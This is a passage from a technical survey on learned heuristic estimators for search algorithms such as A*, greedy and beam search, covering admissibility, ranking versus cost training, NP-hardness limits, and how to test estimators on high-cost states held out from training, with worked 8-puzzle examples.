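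$$h(s) = \min_{b} \left[\, c_{\text{local}}(s,b) + h_0(b) \,\right],$$

where $b$ ranges over the border of the region and $c_{\text{local}}$ is the cost of reaching $b$. For a delivery robot, the network might learn the cost of getting around obstacles within 50 metres, and $h_0$ might be the straight-line distance from there to the goal. The local costs stay in the same range however far away the goal is. If they are exact and $h_0$ is admissible, $h$ is admissible too, because every route to a goal outside the region crosses the border. But the estimate will be far too low if the only bridge, two kilometres on, has closed.

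### Starting from an estimate that already scales

Planning programs can compute rough cost estimates for tasks of any size without learning. A network can start from such an estimate and learn only the correction to it. Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues tried this in *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023), training on small tasks and testing on larger ones from the same domain.

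They used four domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying balls between rooms with a robot gripper, and visiting the cells of a grid. The main experiments used the Neural Logic Machine, a network that applies the same learned rules to any number of objects. For each domain, they trained it on the true costs of states along the cheapest plans for 400 tasks. They also computed two estimates for every state. The *FF heuristic* solves a simplified task in which no action undoes anything, and it can be too high or too low. *LM-cut* finds sets of actions where every plan must use at least one action from each set, and it is admissible.

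The table gives the mean squared error on the larger tasks.

| Estimator | Blocks | Ferry | Gripper | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF alone | 22.8 | 9.77 | 9.93 | 13.9 |
| LM-cut alone | 25.06 | 11.10 | 15.82 | 36.4 |
| Plain network | 2.97 | 118.59 | 68.22 | 21.71 |
| Plain network, raised to LM-cut where lower | 2.74 | 10.50 | 13.38 | 16.38 |
| Network with LM-cut as lower bound | 2.71 | 8.63 | 5.65 | 9.70 |
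| Plain network that corrects FF | 0.83 | 2.98 | 3.69 | 6.49 |
| Network that corrects FF, with LM-cut as lower bound | 0.65 | 3.45 | 3.70 | 5.30 |

The plain network can accept a larger input without predicting its cost accurately. Its typical error was under 2 moves on blocks but about 11 on the ferry tasks. Raising every ferry prediction that was below the LM-cut value to that value removed 91% of the squared error. LM-cut never exceeds the true cost, so most of the error on the ferry tasks came from underestimates.

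Using LM-cut during training works better than raising low predictions afterwards. The network predicts a normal distribution for the true cost, with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The method cuts off the part below the lower bound $l$, rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1, and uses the mean of what remains:

$$h(s) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1 - \Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{l - \mu}{\sigma},$$

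where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $\mu = 12$, $\sigma = 5$ and $l = 20$, the estimate is 22.1, whereas simply raising the prediction gives 20. The bound is different for each state, so the estimate keeps rising with it even if the network's own prediction has levelled off.

The estimate is still inadmissible. The mean always lies above the bound, so the estimate is too high wherever LM-cut equals the true cost.

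Most of the improvement in the table comes from the FF heuristic. A network that only corrects FF had a lower error in every domain than one that only uses the lower bound. Adding the bound to the correction reduced the error on blocks and grids, made no difference on gripper, and increased the error slightly on ferry. On larger tasks, FF rises along with the true cost, and the network predicts only the gap between them, which presumably changes less.

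Greedy search with the last estimator in the table, limited to 10,000 evaluations per task, solved 88% of the test tasks on blocks, compared with 13% for FF alone. It solved 98% on ferry (FF 82%), 98% on grid (FF 86%) and 100% on gripper (FF 96%). The plain network solved 1% of the ferry tasks and none of the gripper tasks. These figures do not include the time needed to compute FF and LM-cut for each state.

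The test tasks were easier than a random selection of large tasks. Núñez-Molina and colleagues needed true costs for them, so they replaced any task that A* could not solve in 30 minutes. The errors are also averages over all states along each plan, including those close to the goal, where costs are low.

### Estimates that cannot be too high

*Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and guarantees admissibility. The method combines *abstractions*, simplified versions of a task that keep only one or two of its variables. A program can solve each abstraction exactly, and the result is a lower bound on the true cost because ignoring variables never makes the task harder. Adding these bounds together could count the same action's cost more than once, so *cost partitioning* divides each action's cost among the abstractions.

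Let $c_P(o)$ be the share of action $o$'s cost that goes to abstraction $P$, and let $h_P(s)$ be the cheapest solution of $P$ at those reduced costs. If the shares of each action add up to no more than its cost, then for a cheapest real plan $\pi$ from state $s$,

$$h^*(s) = \sum_{o \in \pi} c(o) \;\ge\; \sum_P \sum_{o \in \pi} c_P(o) \;\ge\; \sum_P h_P(s).$$

The last step holds because $\pi$ also solves every abstraction, though perhaps not in the cheapest way.

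The network sets only the shares. Its final step turns arbitrary scores into positive fractions that add up to 1 for each action, so the estimate is admissible (never higher than the true cost) even if the network is untrained or the state is outside the training range. A poor choice of shares still makes the estimate low.

A search that uses low estimates can still be impractical. Barral and colleagues trained on small tasks from six domains and ran A* on 348 benchmark tasks, with 30 minutes for each. Their best versions solved 137. A program that calculates the best possible shares at every state solved 157, and one that uses a fast rule of thumb solved 285. The learned version used a graphics processor, but the network accounted for only 3.4% of the evaluation time. Most of the rest was spent preparing its input and solving the abstractions.

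Two domains accounted for the gap between the learned versions and the program that calculates the best possible shares. In logistics, where vehicles deliver parcels, the most successful learned versions solved 18 tasks, compared with 33 for the program. In miconic, an elevator domain, they solved 42, compared with 50. Barral and colleagues suspect that the input to the learned versions leaves out fixed facts that these domains rely on, which would weaken the estimates on larger problems. On blocks and grids, the learned versions did slightly better than the program, presumably because they were faster, since no other shares can give a higher estimate than the best ones.

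### Why exact estimates do not scale

Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Scalability of Heuristic Approximators for NP-Hard Search Problems*, argue that no architecture can achieve some improvements. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a class of problems in scheduling, routing and other fields that have no known fast method. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such methods exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

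Their lemma states that, for certain hard problems in which any two different solution costs are at least $\epsilon$ apart, computing an estimate with error below $\epsilon/2$ at every state is NP-hard. When costs are whole numbers, $\epsilon$ is 1, so rounding an estimate with error below 1/2 gives the true cost. For example, an estimate of 17.3 means that the true cost is 17. Anyone with such an estimator could therefore tell whether a solution of cost 16 or less exists, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

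Running a network takes time roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. Pendurkar and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, either the width or the depth must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Their conclusion requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a developer can spend unlimited time training a separate network for each size. Most complexity theorists also accept the stronger assumption, so the conclusion is probably correct.

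The experiments measured the size of the smallest network that could fit the true costs of a million states. The tasks were sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part, the travelling salesman problem, and stacking blocks. The number of weights needed grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task, up to size 12 for pancakes and size 7 for the travelling salesman problem. Beyond those sizes, the networks needed no more weights, but their errors on new states kept rising, which suggests that they had memorised the training states. For blocks, the growth did not level off. Allowing a larger error reduced the number of weights needed but did not change the pattern.

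These results support the argument less directly than they seem to. The lemma concerns the largest error at any state, while the experiments set a limit on the average squared error over the training states. Training can also fail to find good weights that exist, as Pendurkar and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only small problems, using general-purpose networks without the kind of built-in structure that helped Xu and colleagues.

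The lemma rules out any single estimator design that stays both practical and almost exact as such problems grow. It does not apply to a puzzle of fixed size, such as the 3×3×3 cube, or to the road maps of Xu and colleagues, where Bellman-Ford is already fast. It also does not rule out estimators whose errors grow with the true cost. An estimate that is always within 10% could be wrong by 10 moves at a true cost of 100, far more than half a move, and still be useful. For some problems, including the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, even guaranteeing an estimate within 10% is NP-hard.

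Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, but its length is easy to estimate roughly. Let $m$ be the number of blocks that are in the wrong place or rest on one that is. Each of these blocks has to move at least once, and putting them all on the table before building the final stacks takes at most two moves per block. The shortest plan therefore takes between $m$ and $2m$ moves, so a network that corrects $m$ only has to predict a factor between 1 and 2, however many blocks there are.

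## What a search algorithm does with a wrong estimate

How much harm an estimation error does depends on the search algorithm. If an estimator returns half the true cost for every state, greedy search works as well as it would with exact estimates, but A\* can examine millions of extra states.

### Crossing a plateau

Suppose an estimator is exact up to 20 moves and returns 20 for every state further away, and a search starts 26 moves from the goal. Every state within six moves of the start then has the estimate 20. For these states, the A\* score $f = g + h$ is the path cost plus 20, so A\* expands them in order of path cost, as breadth-first search does. If every step opens 10 new states, the number of states within six moves is

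$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^6 = 1{,}111{,}111.$$

The 111,111 states within five moves score less than 26, the cost of the solution, so A\* has to expand them all. The million states at six moves tie with the solution, and the tie-breaking rule decides how many of them A\* expands. With exact estimates and favorable tie-breaking, 26 expansions would be enough. Each additional move that the plateau covers multiplies the work by 10.

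How greedy search behaves on the plateau also depends on its tie-breaking rule. If it expands the oldest state first, it too searches breadth-first. If it expands the newest first, it may leave the plateau quickly or go a long way in the wrong direction.

Beam search does a fixed amount of work per step but may discard the route off the plateau. With a beam of 1,000 states, it can keep every state up to the third step. At each of the fourth, fifth and sixth steps, it has 10,000 equally rated candidates and keeps a tenth of them. If only one route leads off the plateau, the chance of keeping it is $1/10 \times 1/10 \times 1/10$, or 1 in 1,000. The widest beams that Chervov and colleagues used held about 17 million states, enough for every state on this plateau.

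### Estimates that are too low

If no estimate exceeds the true cost, A\* still returns a cheapest path. But it must first expand every state it can reach along a path on which every state's score (the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost) is below the cost of that cheapest path, so lower estimates can make it expand more states.

Suppose the start is 20 moves from the goal and every estimate is half the true cost. A state $k$ moves in the wrong direction has a path cost of $k$ and a true remaining cost of $20 + k$, so its score is

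$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + k) = 10 + 1.5k.$$

This is below 20 for every $k$ up to 6, so A\* explores wrong directions six moves deep. With 10 new states per step, that is again about a million states. With exact estimates, the first wrong move would already score 22, and A\* would never expand it.

An error that is the same at every state does no harm. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that A\* performs identically with two estimators if both give the same difference between every pair of states. Subtracting 5 from every estimate, including the goal's, therefore does not affect its performance. In practice, the goal's estimate stays at zero while underestimates often grow with distance from the goal, so the differences between states change.

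Underestimates can trap greedy search, even though it has no optimality guarantee to lose. If the estimates in one region are too low compared with the rest, greedy search explores that region before anything else. The depression regions described by Hadar and colleagues have this effect, and false short links mislead graph search in a similar way.

### Estimates that are too high

Overestimates can make A\* miss the cheapest path, but the size of the largest overestimate limits the extra cost of the path it returns. Suppose a cheapest path costs $C^*$, and $h(v) \le h^*(v) + e$ for every state $v$ on it. Suppose also that $h$ is zero at the goal and that A\* *reopens* states, meaning that it puts an already expanded state back in the queue when it finds a cheaper way to reach it. A\* then returns a solution that costs at most $C^* + e$.

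To prove this, pause the search at any moment before it ends. Let $v$ be the first state on the cheapest path that A\* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible path cost, $g^*(v)$. If $v$ is the start, it is in the queue with path cost zero. Otherwise, A\* has expanded the state before $v$ at that state's lowest path cost. This put $v$ in the queue with path cost $g^*(v)$, by reopening it if necessary. Its score is

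$$f(v) = g^*(v) + h(v) \;\le\; g^*(v) + h^*(v) + e = C^* + e.$$

A\* always takes the state with the lowest score. When it takes a goal it reached at cost $C$, that goal's score is $C$, so $C \le f(v) \le C^* + e$.

Futuhi and Sturtevant state this result as a theorem. It also covers proportional errors. If no estimate on the path is more than 10% too high, $e$ is at most 10% of $C^*$, so the solution costs at most 10% more than necessary.

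The bound depends on whether the search uses reopening. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer proved in 2014 that, without reopening, the excess cost is at most a sum over the steps of a lowest-cost path. Each step after the first adds the amount, if any, by which the drop in the estimate exceeds the step's cost. If the errors along a 20-move path alternate between 0 and +2, starting at 0, the error drops by 2 ten times, so the bound is 20, compared with 2 with reopening.

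The average error gives no such limit. An estimator that is exact at 999,999 states and 50 moves too high at one other state has an average error of 0.00005 moves. If the only 10-move solution passes through the overestimated state, that state's score is 60, and A\* will return a 59-move solution first if there is one. DeepCubeA's average overestimate of 0.24 moves therefore does not limit how long a solution could be. The proof needs the largest overestimate on a lowest-cost path, which a developer usually cannot measure for out-of-range states without their true costs.

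### The right order with the wrong numbers

Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that greedy search can return an overlong path even with exact estimates. Their supplement gives an example with five places, including a start A and a goal E. One route goes from A to B (cost 8), then to E (cost 3), for a total of 11. The other goes from A to C (2), D (4) and E (4), for a total of 10. The true remaining costs are 3 at B, 8 at C and 4 at D.

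Greedy search expands A and compares B with C. It chooses B, because 3 is less than 8, and returns the route with cost 11. A\* scores B at $8 + 3 = 11$ and C at $2 + 8 = 10$, so it chooses C and finds the lower-cost route.

Halving or doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged. The table shows the effect on both algorithms.

| Estimates for B, C and D | Greedy search expands | Greedy cost | A\* expands | A\* cost |
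|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 3, 8, 4 | A, B | 11 | A, C, D | 10 |
| Halved: 1.5, 4, 2 | A, B | 11 | A, C, D, B | 10 |
| Doubled: 6, 16, 8 | A, B | 11 | A, B | 11 |

Greedy search does the same thing in every row, and so does a beam search of width 1. With halved estimates, B scores 9.5, so A\* has to examine it before it can accept a route that costs 10. With doubled estimates, B scores 14 and C scores 18, so A\* goes through B and returns the more expensive route.

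An estimator that compresses high costs can still guide greedy and beam search if it preserves their order. But when the compression is strong, small errors can change that order. For example, if true costs of 40 and 50 receive estimates of 20.1 and 20.2, a random error of 0.2 in either estimate can reverse them.

### Training for order or for cost

Chrestien and colleagues extend the idea of training directly on the order from greedy search to A\*. They define the ideal search as one that expands only the states on a single cheapest path, and prove that this happens exactly when, at every step, the state on that path scores lower than everything else in the queue. Their training objective penalises violations of this condition. For a state $i$ on the path and a competing state $j$ in the queue, the penalty is

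$$\log\left(1 + e^{r}\right), \qquad r = \alpha\,[g(i) - g(j)] + [h(i) - h(j)],$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for A\* and $\alpha = 0$ for greedy search. In the five-place example with exact estimates, C competes with B. For A\*, $r = (2 - 8) + (8 - 3) = -1$ and the penalty is 0.31. For greedy search, $r = 5$ and the penalty is 5.0, so training would push C's estimate below B's even though C is further from the goal.

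One argument against training on cost concerns the states beside the solution path. Developers often take their labels from solved problems, which supply costs only for states on the path. An estimator can match all of these labels and still give a neighbouring state a much lower estimate, which draws the search off the path. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates this failure with a small planning task. Correct labels for the neighbours would prevent it, but computing them means solving a new problem from each neighbour.

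Values learned for ranking can't be read as costs. In one of Chrestien and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a 5×5 grid between opposite corners, and the true costs run from 0 to 8. After training on one path, the values ranged from about −192 to 192. They ranked the states well enough for A\* to follow the path without a detour, but nobody could use them to estimate how many moves remained.

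The experiments covered eight kinds of problem. For the three grid problems, the researchers also tested larger or harder problems than those in training. For example, they trained on 15×15 mazes and 5×5 sliding puzzles, then tested on mazes of up to 60×60 and puzzles of up to 7×7. Solutions to the sliding puzzles averaged about 150 moves at the training size and more than 320 at the largest size, so many of the larger puzzles were probably outside the training range.

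A\* solved more problems with the ranking objective than with squared error in all 16 comparisons. Greedy search solved more problems with its matching ranking objective in 12 comparisons and the same number in the other four, so the paper's claim that ranking is always better is slightly too strong.

The ranking objective also had more training data, since it used neighbours of the path as well as the path itself. Chrestien and colleagues included a simpler ranking objective that uses only states on the path, which helps separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the extra data. The table gives the percentage of test problems that A\* solved.

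| Problem | Cost, path states only | Ranking, path states only | Ranking, path and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| Maze, 60×60 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7×7 | 32 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the gain came with the switch to ranking on the elevator tasks, and with the neighbours on the largest mazes. The experiment did not include a cost estimator trained on correct labels for the same neighbours, so it cannot show whether ranking would still outperform such an estimator.

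Núñez-Molina and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they trained the published ranking program on their own small tasks and tested it on larger ones. All the networks were of the same general type, but their main results came from a different type. The table gives the percentage of larger tasks that greedy search solved within 10,000 evaluations.

| Task | FF alone | Cost network that corrects FF | Plain cost network | Ranking network |
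|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13 | 70 | 38 | 24 |
| Ferry | 82 | 1 | 1 | 61 |
| Gripper | 96 | 36 | 19 | did not run |
| Grid | 86 | 99 | 100 | 0 |

The paper concludes that estimating cost works better than ranking overall. The cost networks in its table have an advantage because they start from the FF heuristic, but the plain cost network also beat the ranking network on blocks and grids. On ferry tasks, the ranking network won by a wide margin.

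The test has other weaknesses. The ranking program was a separate implementation whose settings the researchers did not tune for these tasks, and it ran out of memory on gripper even with 512 gigabytes. Its complete failure on grids, where FF alone solved 86%, may reflect a problem with the setup as much as a weakness of ranking. The researchers also say that Chrestien and colleagues did not test larger problems, which is true of the five domains with randomly divided tasks but not of the three grid domains.

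*Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) makes a more even comparison, running three cost methods and three ranking methods with the same range of settings. Its estimators turn each state into a graph, count small patterns in it, and add up the counts with learned weights. With the best settings for each, the best ranking method solved 447 of 900 test tasks, and the best cost method solved 431. When the settings could also differ between domains, ranking did much better on one domain (47 tasks against 30) and slightly worse on another (46 against 51). Here too, only the ranking methods had access to neighbouring states.

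These results favour ranking when the estimator is only needed to guide a search, but the advantage is often small and partly due to the extra states. They also favour matching the training objective to the search algorithm. On the largest mazes, A\* solved 49% with an estimator trained for A\* and 37% with one trained for greedy search.

### Does a lower loss mean a better search?

Chen's experiment covered 1,152 combinations of settings. The settings determined which patterns the estimator counted, how it discarded redundant ones and how it learned the weights. Each combination had 900 test tasks, for a total of up to 1,036,800 planning runs.

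Chen then checked whether the training results predicted the number of tasks solved. For the three methods that estimate cost, the correlation between the final training objective and the number of tasks solved was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the ranking methods it was weak, with confidence intervals between −0.32 and 0.25. Even a correlation of −0.32 would account for only about a tenth of the variation in tasks solved. Training time and model size were not strong predictors either.

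A developer who compares many estimators should therefore not expect the one with the lowest training loss to guide search best. Chen measured loss only on the training data, so loss on held-out problems might be more informative. The estimators were also all linear. Each run lasted at most one minute, so a more accurate but slower estimator could do worse because it evaluated fewer states in that time.

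Slow evaluation is only part of the explanation, because Bettker et al. and Hadar et al. both found that some less accurate networks guided the search better. An average loss counts every state equally, but a search may depend on a few comparisons between a state on the solution path and the alternatives.

### Penalising overestimates

The direction of errors matters to anyone who needs the guarantee of A\*. Futuhi and Sturtevant designed a training loss that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates, and used it to compress *pattern databases*, which are tables of the exact cost of every state in a simplified puzzle. One such table covers only the eight corner pieces of Rubik's Cube and has about 88 million entries. Its values never exceed the true cost of the whole cube, because solving the cube also solves its corners.

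The network predicts a probability $p_k$ for each possible cost $k$. If the correct table value is $c$, the loss is

$$-\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{c} \left(\frac{k}{c}\right)^{\beta} p_k\right) \;-\; \eta \log p_c.$$

The first term gives full credit for probability on the correct value, partial credit for lower values and none for higher ones. A larger $\beta$ reduces the credit for low values, which makes the estimates stronger but riskier. The second term, with a small weight $\eta$, encourages the network to find the exact value.

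Suppose $c = 8$, $\beta = 1$, and the network gives 8 a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 is on 7, the first term is $-\log(0.6 + 0.4 \times 7/8) = 0.05$. If it is on 9, the first term is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, ten times as high. The usual classification loss is 0.51 in both cases.

Futuhi and Sturtevant tested the loss on four tables. The network for the corner table overestimated 3 in 10 million entries, compared with 2 in 1,000 after ordinary training, and its average estimate matched the table's. On a table for seven edge pieces, the overestimation rate fell from 1.4% to 0.002%, but the network's average estimate was 7.45 moves, below the table's 8.51. The network was still stronger than a conventionally compressed table of similar size, which averaged 6.83 and never overestimated.

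These low rates still imply about 26 overestimated entries in the corner table and about 10,000 in the seven-edge table. The paper calls the corner network fully admissible. It also concludes that the loss brought the rate below one in a million, but only the corner network's rate is that low.

An overestimated entry need not break the guarantee for the real cube. The whole cube usually takes more moves to solve than its corners alone, so an estimate can exceed the table value and still be below the number of moves the whole cube needs. If it exceeds that number too, the earlier bound applies. For example, if the largest overestimate on a shortest path is one move, A\* with reopening returns a solution at most one move too long.

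The paper also bounds how well results from training problems carry over to new ones. One bound concerns the largest overestimate on each problem's optimal path. With high probability, its expected value on new problems is at most its average over $N$ training problems plus a term that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing that term to 0.1 requires 100 training problems per state, or 8.8 billion for the corner table. Other bounds in the paper depend mainly on the size of the network instead.

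All of these bounds assume that the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, and most also assume a fixed goal. They limit only the average error over that distribution, so the error on a single problem can be much larger. A bound derived from cubes up to 10 moves from solved does not apply to cubes 20 moves away. The experiments do not test this case either, because the training examples came from the complete tables and included the highest costs.

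## Tests that hold out high-cost cases

To find out how an estimator behaves beyond its training cost range, a developer has to hold high-cost states out of training and test on them. The usual random split almost guarantees that the test set contains no states outside that range.

### Why a random split misses the failure

In a random split, the developer shuffles the labelled states, trains on most of them and tests on the rest, so the test costs follow the same distribution as the training costs. The 8-puzzle has eight sliding tiles and one empty square on a 3×3 board. If the goal has the empty square in a corner, 181,440 states can reach it, and the two farthest need 31 moves. If the developer tests on a random fifth of these states, the test includes states outside the training range only when both 31-move states land in it. This happens about 4% of the time, and even then only two of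 the 36,288 test states are out of range.

Longer test scrambles don't reliably add high-cost cases, because a long enough scramble produces a random position. Agostinelli and colleagues trained DeepCubeA on cubes scrambled with up to 30 turns and tested it on 1,000 cubes scrambled with between 1,000 and 10,000. According to the counts in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*, a random sample of 1,000 cubes contains on average about 0.5 that need 23 turns to solve and practically none that need more. Agostinelli and colleagues also tested on 500 random positions of the 15 puzzle, which had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including any of the puzzle's 17 hardest positions.

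An overall average can also hide errors on the few high-cost states that a test does contain. If an estimator were 5 moves too low on every 8-puzzle state beyond 27 moves and exact everywhere else, its mean signed error would be only −0.13 moves.

### A split by cost, worked on the 8-puzzle

The steps below are a proposed design, and the estimator in the example is hypothetical.

1. Compute the true cost of every state with a breadth-first search from the goal. OEIS's *A089473*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists how many states lie at each distance and includes a short program that reproduces the list. The counts depend on the goal. With the empty square in the centre, Pfoertner (2003), in *A089474*, gives a maximum of 30 moves instead of 31.
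2. Choose a cutoff. A cutoff of 20 leaves 54,802 states for training and 126,638 above it. (With the centre goal, the same cutoff would leave 63,307 for training.)
3. Train only on states up to the cutoff, selected by true cost and not by the length of the walk that produced them. Use exact labels first, so that label errors do not get mixed up with the effect of the cutoff.
4. Choose the network's settings without looking at the states above 20. One way is to train on costs up to 16, compare settings on costs from 17 to 20, and then retrain the winner on everything up to 20.
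5. Test on the states above the cutoff and report the results separately for each true cost.

Suppose the trained estimator is exact up to 20 moves and returns 20 for everything beyond.

| True cost | States | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 17,110 | −1 |
| 22 | 23,952 | −2 |
| 23 | 20,224 | −3 |
| 24 | 24,047 | −4 |
| 25 | 15,578 | −5 |
| 26 | 14,560 | −6 |
| 27 | 6,274 | −7 |
| 28 | 3,910 | −8 |
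| 29 | 760 | −9 |
| 30 | 221 | −10 |
| 31 | 2 | −11 |

The mean signed error over all 126,638 out-of-range states is −3.7, but this mostly reflects the 91% of states between 21 and 26 moves. Only the separate rows show that the error grows by a full move for every extra move of true cost, which indicates a plateau.

Repeating the test with other cutoffs, such as 12, 16 and 24, would show whether the error depends on the true cost or on how far that cost exceeds the cutoff.

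Bettker and colleagues compared sampling methods on seven tasks, including the 8-puzzle, and their breadth-first network comes close to this design. It was trained on the 1% of states nearest the goal, which by the counts above all lie within 12 moves, so about 99% of the puzzle's states were outside its training range. When the networks were trained on exact labels, greedy search expanded 930 states on average with the breadth-first network and 85 with the random-walk network.

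The result is bad, but 930 expansions is still far fewer than the tens of thousands a search without estimates would need on a typical position. The network must therefore have learned something near the goal that remained useful much further away. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between 930 and 85 comes from the missing high costs, because the breadth-first states were also less varied than the random-walk states.

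### What each measure misses

No single measure is enough for this test. The table shows how the estimator stuck at 20 would score on five measures.

| Measure, for true costs above 20 | Score when stuck at 20 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error at each cost | −1 to −11 | Errors of +5 and −5 at the same cost cancel out |
| Slope of the mean prediction against true cost | 0 (ideal: 1) | A constant error, and scatter around the mean |
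| Ranking accuracy | 50%, counting ties as half right | Whether the numbers are anywhere near the true costs |
| Share of states overestimated | 0% | The size of the overestimates, and how low the other predictions are |
| States expanded by a search | Depends on the algorithm | Whether the estimates are too high or too low |

On the fourth measure, this estimator looks perfect. It never overestimates, so a developer who checks only for admissibility would approve it.

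Ranking accuracy is informative only if both states in each pair are out of range. The stuck estimator correctly ranks 70% of all pairs of 8-puzzle states with different true costs, because it places every out-of-range state above every state fewer than 20 moves from the goal. When both states are out of range, it does no better than chance.

A better ranking score does not guarantee a more efficient search. Bettker and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and true order of states, averaged over seven planning tasks. Networks trained on states from a breadth-first search scored 0.30, and those trained on states from a depth-first search scored 0.24. Yet greedy search expanded more states when it used the breadth-first networks. A more relevant test for greedy search would measure how often the neighbour with the lowest predicted cost is closer to the goal.

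The size of the error can be just as misleading. On the 8-puzzle, Bettker and colleagues' baseline network, trained on walks of up to 200 moves, was wrong by 80 moves on average, while a simple count of unsatisfied goal conditions was wrong by 15. Yet greedy search expanded 174 states with the network and 608 with the count.

The number of states expanded matters most to someone who only wants solutions, but it depends on the search algorithm, its tie-breaking rule and its limits. A fair comparison keeps all three fixed and groups the starting states by true cost. Unsolved starting states should stay in the average and count as having reached the limit.

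### Shrinkage toward the mean

A developer who plots predictions against true costs may see high costs underestimated even when the training data covered the full range. This effect of least-squares training is the most likely false alarm in a test by cost.

A network can underestimate the highest cost even when every state was in its training data and no better predictions are possible. In an example with four states, the first two look identical to the network and have true costs of 10 and 20, so the best prediction for both is 15. The other two also look identical to each other and have true costs of 20 and 30, so the best prediction for both is 25. Grouped by true cost, the state that costs 10 has a prediction of 15, the two that cost 20 have an average prediction of 20, and the state that costs 30 has a prediction of 25, which is 5 too low.

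The general rule involves $R^2$, the share of the variation in true cost that the predictions account for. Let $y$ be the true cost and $p$ the least-squares prediction. The remaining error $y - p$ is uncorrelated with $p$, since otherwise rescaling the predictions would reduce the squared error. Therefore $\mathrm{Cov}(p, y) = \mathrm{Var}(p)$, and the slope of the best straight line for predicting $p$ from $y$ is

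$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R^2.$$

In the four-state example, the variances are 25 and 50, so the slope is 0.5. With $R^2 = 0.8$, states whose true cost is 10 above the mean have predictions about 8 above it.

The mean true cost of the 8-puzzle is 21.97 moves. A network trained on the full range with $R^2 = 0.8$ would predict about 29.2 for a state at 31 moves, an error of −1.8. At 21 moves, just below the mean, the error would be about +0.2. These figures assume that the average prediction changes linearly with true cost, which is an approximation. The same pull toward the mean may partly explain the contraction that *S1-Omni* reported for molecules with extreme properties.

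To separate shrinkage from the effect of the cutoff, the developer needs a control model trained on the full range, with the same architecture, settings and number of training states. The developer should compare the two models on states that neither has seen. To do this, the developer can divide the puzzle's states into five random parts and test on each in turn. With one part set aside, the restricted model trains on about 43,800 states within 20 moves, and the control trains on the same number drawn from all distances. The five rounds test every state once, including both states at 31 moves.

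The result to report is the difference between the two models' errors at each true cost. If the true cost is 31 moves and the restricted model's estimate is 11 moves too low while the control's is 1.8 too low, the cutoff accounts for about 9.2 moves of the error. If both estimates are 1.8 moves too low, the cutoff has not measurably increased the error.

A second check is to group the states by prediction instead of true cost. This removes the shrinkage for a least-squares model tested on the distribution it was trained on. In the four-state example, the states with a prediction of 25 have an average true cost of exactly 25. A plateau still shows up under this grouping, since all the 8-puzzle states for which the stuck estimator predicts 20 moves have an average true cost of 23.3. This check needs a test set with the full mix of costs, because removing the low-cost states would make even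 a sound model's predictions look too low.

### Varying size and cost separately

In tests on larger instances, such as the bigger maps of Xu and colleagues, size and cost usually increase together. A test that separates their effects needs both large instances with low costs and small instances with high costs.

Sliding puzzles make it easy to hold out high-cost cases. Suppose a network accepts boards of different sizes and trains only on 3×3 boards within 20 moves of the goal. The test states then fall into four groups. The counts for the larger board, the 15 puzzle, come from OEIS sequence *A089484*.

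| Board | True cost 0 to 20 | True cost 21 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 54,802 states (some set aside for testing) | 126,638 states |
| 4×4 | about 3.4 million states | about 2.5 billion states |

Comparing the columns within a row shows the effect of higher cost at a fixed board size, and comparing the rows within a column shows the effect of a larger board at a fixed cost. If the network does badly only on large boards with high costs, it has a problem with the combination that testing either change alone would not reveal.

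However, a 4×4 board 20 moves from the goal is less disordered than a 3×3 board at the same cost. Twenty moves is close to the average for the 3×3 board, but the 4×4 average is 52.59 moves according to *15-Puzzle Optimal Solver*, so a 4×4 board at 20 moves still has many tiles in place. A network could do well on such boards because they look nearly solved. Adding 4×4 boards at around 50 moves would test more typical positions, but only the control trained on the full range could show how much of any error comes from the cost.

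### Where true costs come from

Exhaustive search gives the exact cost of every state, including the rarest ones. It takes seconds on the 8-puzzle but is a major project on the next size up, the 15-puzzle, which has more than 10 trillion states. *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search* (Korf and Schultze, 2005) describes the first complete breadth-first search of the 15-puzzle. The search needed up to 1.4 terabytes of disk space, and because such a search can run for weeks, Korf and Schultze designed the program to survive crashes and power failures. To save space, the program deletes each layer of states after generating the next. It can therefore count the states at each distance and identify the hardest ones, but it leaves no table for looking up the cost of an arbitrary state. Such a table would take up about 10 terabytes at one byte per state.

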